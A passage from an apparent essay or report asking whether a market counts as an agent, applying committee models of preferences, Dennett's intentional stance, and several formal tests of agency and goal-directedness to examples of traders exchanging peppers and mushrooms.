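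Committees are almost as easy to find. A committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options, and splitting states can remove cycles. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2019 essay, a reader suggested that cyclic preferences would do little harm to an agent that noticed when it was going in circles. Wentworth answered that the agent's memory is part of its state, so its full state never repeats and it too behaves like a committee. Another reader imagined someone who, whenever they get a pizza topping, prefers all the toppings they haven't tried. Wentworth said a committee could represent this person as well, though he thought it better to treat them as learning what they like. With ten toppings, the committee would have to rank 5,120 states, one for each combination of the current topping and the others already tried.

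Wentworth denied that his theory fits everything. He compared preferences to an electric field, in which moving a charge around a closed loop takes no net energy. Most conceivable fields lack this property, and he considered the absence of cycles a similarly strong constraint on behavior. His answer is good if we fix the options before looking at the swaps, but not if we can keep splitting states until the cycles disappear.

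Triviality is a more serious problem for committees in the mind than for committees in a market. We can identify a market's members without looking at the group's behavior, and ask Alice and Bob separately what they would accept. From their answers we can predict which offers the pair will refuse, and that prediction could be wrong.

### Counting the members

We could also guard against triviality by counting the members a committee needs, a number called the order dimension of its preferences. A reader of Wentworth's essay argued that subagents are a poor model if this number grows faster than the logarithm of the number of options. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so such a committee could need more members than there are atoms.

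Suppose the world has 100 yes-or-no features, and so 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states. If an agent wants as many of these features as possible but won't give up one for another, its committee needs only 100 members. But some preferences, like those over the twenty pizzas, need half as many members as there are options, which here would be about 6 × 10²⁹.

Someone replied that human preferences are not a random sample of all possible partial orders. People can care only so much about tiny changes, and they tend to care about the same features they use to predict the world. Hardly anyone has preferences about "grue", a color philosophers invented that is green until a certain date and blue afterwards. If each member cares about one ordinary feature, a small committee may be enough. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion proved it, and the first reader had already conceded that special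 structure might change the conclusion.

By this standard, the committee is a compact description of a market. If each of a thousand traders could have either of two baskets, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible allocations, but the committee would need at most a thousand members. This compactness doesn't make the market more like a single utility maximizer, whose committee has one member.

### Agents and devices

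The tests of agency in philosophy and computer science involve more than checking whether some utility function fits. Their examples are mostly people, mice, thermostats and stones, so the verdicts on markets are this report's own applications of the criteria.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thinks we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. To apply his test, we have to choose which behavior to predict and which other method of prediction to compare with the intentional stance. For a market, the natural alternative is to study the traders.

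Treating a market as having beliefs often works well, since a price of 60 cents for a rain contract can be a good forecast, but treating it as having desires is less helpful. No sensible owner of both 3Com and Palm would have valued the rest of 3Com at minus $22 billion, and Lamont and Thaler had to look at who could borrow Palm shares to explain why that error lasted.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal pursued with occasional mistakes. An observer initially assigns equal probability to a system being a device or an agent, then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well each description explains its actions. Before making this comparison, we have to specify the inputs and outputs, the possible rules and the possible goals.

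They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the probability each description assigned to the triangle's movements, so lower is better.

| Movement | Device | Agent with one goal | Agent that can change goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | About the same |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About the same |
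| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | 30.3 |

If an agent can have only one goal, the last movement favors a device by odds of about a trillion to one, but if an agent can change goals, it favors an agent by even greater odds.

Alice and Bob's market raises the same issue, because its weights change when wealth moves. An observer who allows only one utility function over totals will probably classify the market as a device, while one who lets the goal change may find an agent. But Orseau and colleagues count a system that switches goals as an agent only if it switches rarely, and in a real market wealth moves with every change in prices.

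Whether a market is an agent is unclear even if the distribution of wealth never changes. When Alice and Bob are equally rich, "spend half the money on each good" describes their purchases about as simply as "maximize peppers times mushrooms". Thermostats are borderline for the same reason, since "turn on the heating when it's cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

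### Whether the market would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behavior if their actions had different effects. A firm would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat wouldn't adapt to a heater that cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

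"Discovering Agents" proposes finding agents by experiment. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The experimenter changes this to 10% and gives the mouse time to learn. If the mouse starts going left, and wouldn't have changed if its choice made no difference to whether it got the cheese, its movement counts as a decision. Before running such an experiment, we have to choose the variables, find a way to change each one, and make sure the system can learn about the changes.

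Suppose half the peppers that Alice and Bob buy begin to spoil, and they change what they buy. If our model contains only total purchases and total goods, the market appears to be one agent. If it contains each trader's purchases and basket, we find two agents with different goals. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in machine learning, where one part of a system chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. They find two agents in a detailed model of the system and one in a coarser model, and they regard both models as accurate. Their method can also mistakenly count a person and a robot as one agent when the two share a goal.

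A more revealing experiment is to change an effect that the traders can produce only together. In the example of people storing peppers without crop insurance, everyone would have gained if everyone had stored slightly more and so lowered the price. Suppose an official fixes the price at the level it would have reached anyway, so that storing more no longer lowers it. An agent acting for all the traders would then have less reason to store peppers and would store fewer. The traders themselves would store as many as before, because none of them had taken their effect on the price into account. So if the proposed goal is the traders' common benefit, the market isn't an agent, although the traders in it are.

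### How much a goal explains

MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal, more or less competently, than by guessing at random. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on that goal has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score the same, because the score measures only how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident.

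To calculate a score, we have to specify the system's decisions and what it might care about. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the second choice matters a great deal. If we allow any utility function over the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the highest score.

The pepper market is an example. Suppose an outsider repeatedly offers 105 peppers for 50 mushrooms to a market that has 100 of each. Half the time Carol owns everything and accepts, and half the time Alice and Bob own everything and refuse. If we consider only goals that depend on the market's totals, none predicts its answers better than a coin toss, so the market scores 0. If we allow goals that depend on who owns what, a suitable utility function predicts every answer, and the market scores 0.69.

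The higher score is weak evidence of a goal. Each allocation in this example can follow only one answer from one set of owners, so we could find a utility function that fits any fixed pattern of answers, even one where Carol refuses and Alice and Bob accept. The score would be better evidence if the same allocations came up in many different offers. The score of 0 is also unreliable. If Carol owned everything 80% of the time, the market would score 0.19 for totals, the same as the mouse, although nobody's preferences had changed.

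### Beliefs and aims of a group

Philosophers have asked similar questions about courts, committees and companies. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent to represent its surroundings, have motivations about how those surroundings should be, and be able to act on both. To apply these conditions to a group, we have to say who belongs to it, which attitudes are the group's own and how its members form them.

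Voting can make a group's beliefs inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Suppose one trader expects a strike and a drought, a second expects only the strike, and a third expects only the drought. A majority expects a strike and a majority expects a drought, but a majority denies that both will happen. If these traders are equally wealthy, nearly certain and follow Kelly's rule, contracts on the strike, the drought and both together will cost about 67, 67 and 33 cents. Those prices are consistent, so a market can satisfy the first condition better than a vote.

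Markets do much worse on motivation. A company has a board that can adopt an aim and spend money on it, whereas Alice and Bob have no procedure for adopting a common aim. Each trader also acts only for themselves, so no one acts for the market on the beliefs in its prices. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) distinguishes group agency from collective intelligence, which is more about solving problems. Hayek's market has plenty of collective intelligence but little group agency.

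The paper also mentions a philosophical tradition that bases group agency on shared intentions and joint commitments. Strangers who trade through an exchange share little beyond its rules. John and David's pizza contract is a joint commitment, so a market with many such contracts would come closer to being a group agent.

### Whether agency is a matter of perspective

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that all such verdicts depend on arbitrary choices, including where we draw a system's boundary and what we count as the source of its actions. The pepper market has no obvious boundary. If we exclude the outsider, buying her peppers is something the market does, but if we include her, the purchase is an exchange between members, like Ada and Ben's first swap.

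*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of a system. It proposes ranking systems in three classes by how they process information from their environment, and recognizing agency only in the highest. But we can't say what comes from a market's environment until we have drawn the market's boundary, so the result still depends on the observer.

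The objection also goes too far. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we have chosen the ground or another train, the answer isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we have chosen the traders, the offers and the outcomes, it is a fact that Alice and Bob refuse 105 peppers for 50 mushrooms. The choices aren't entirely arbitrary either, because some descriptions suit a purpose better than others. An outsider who wants 50 mushrooms needs to know who owns them. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can look at the price of the rain contract without considering the traders.
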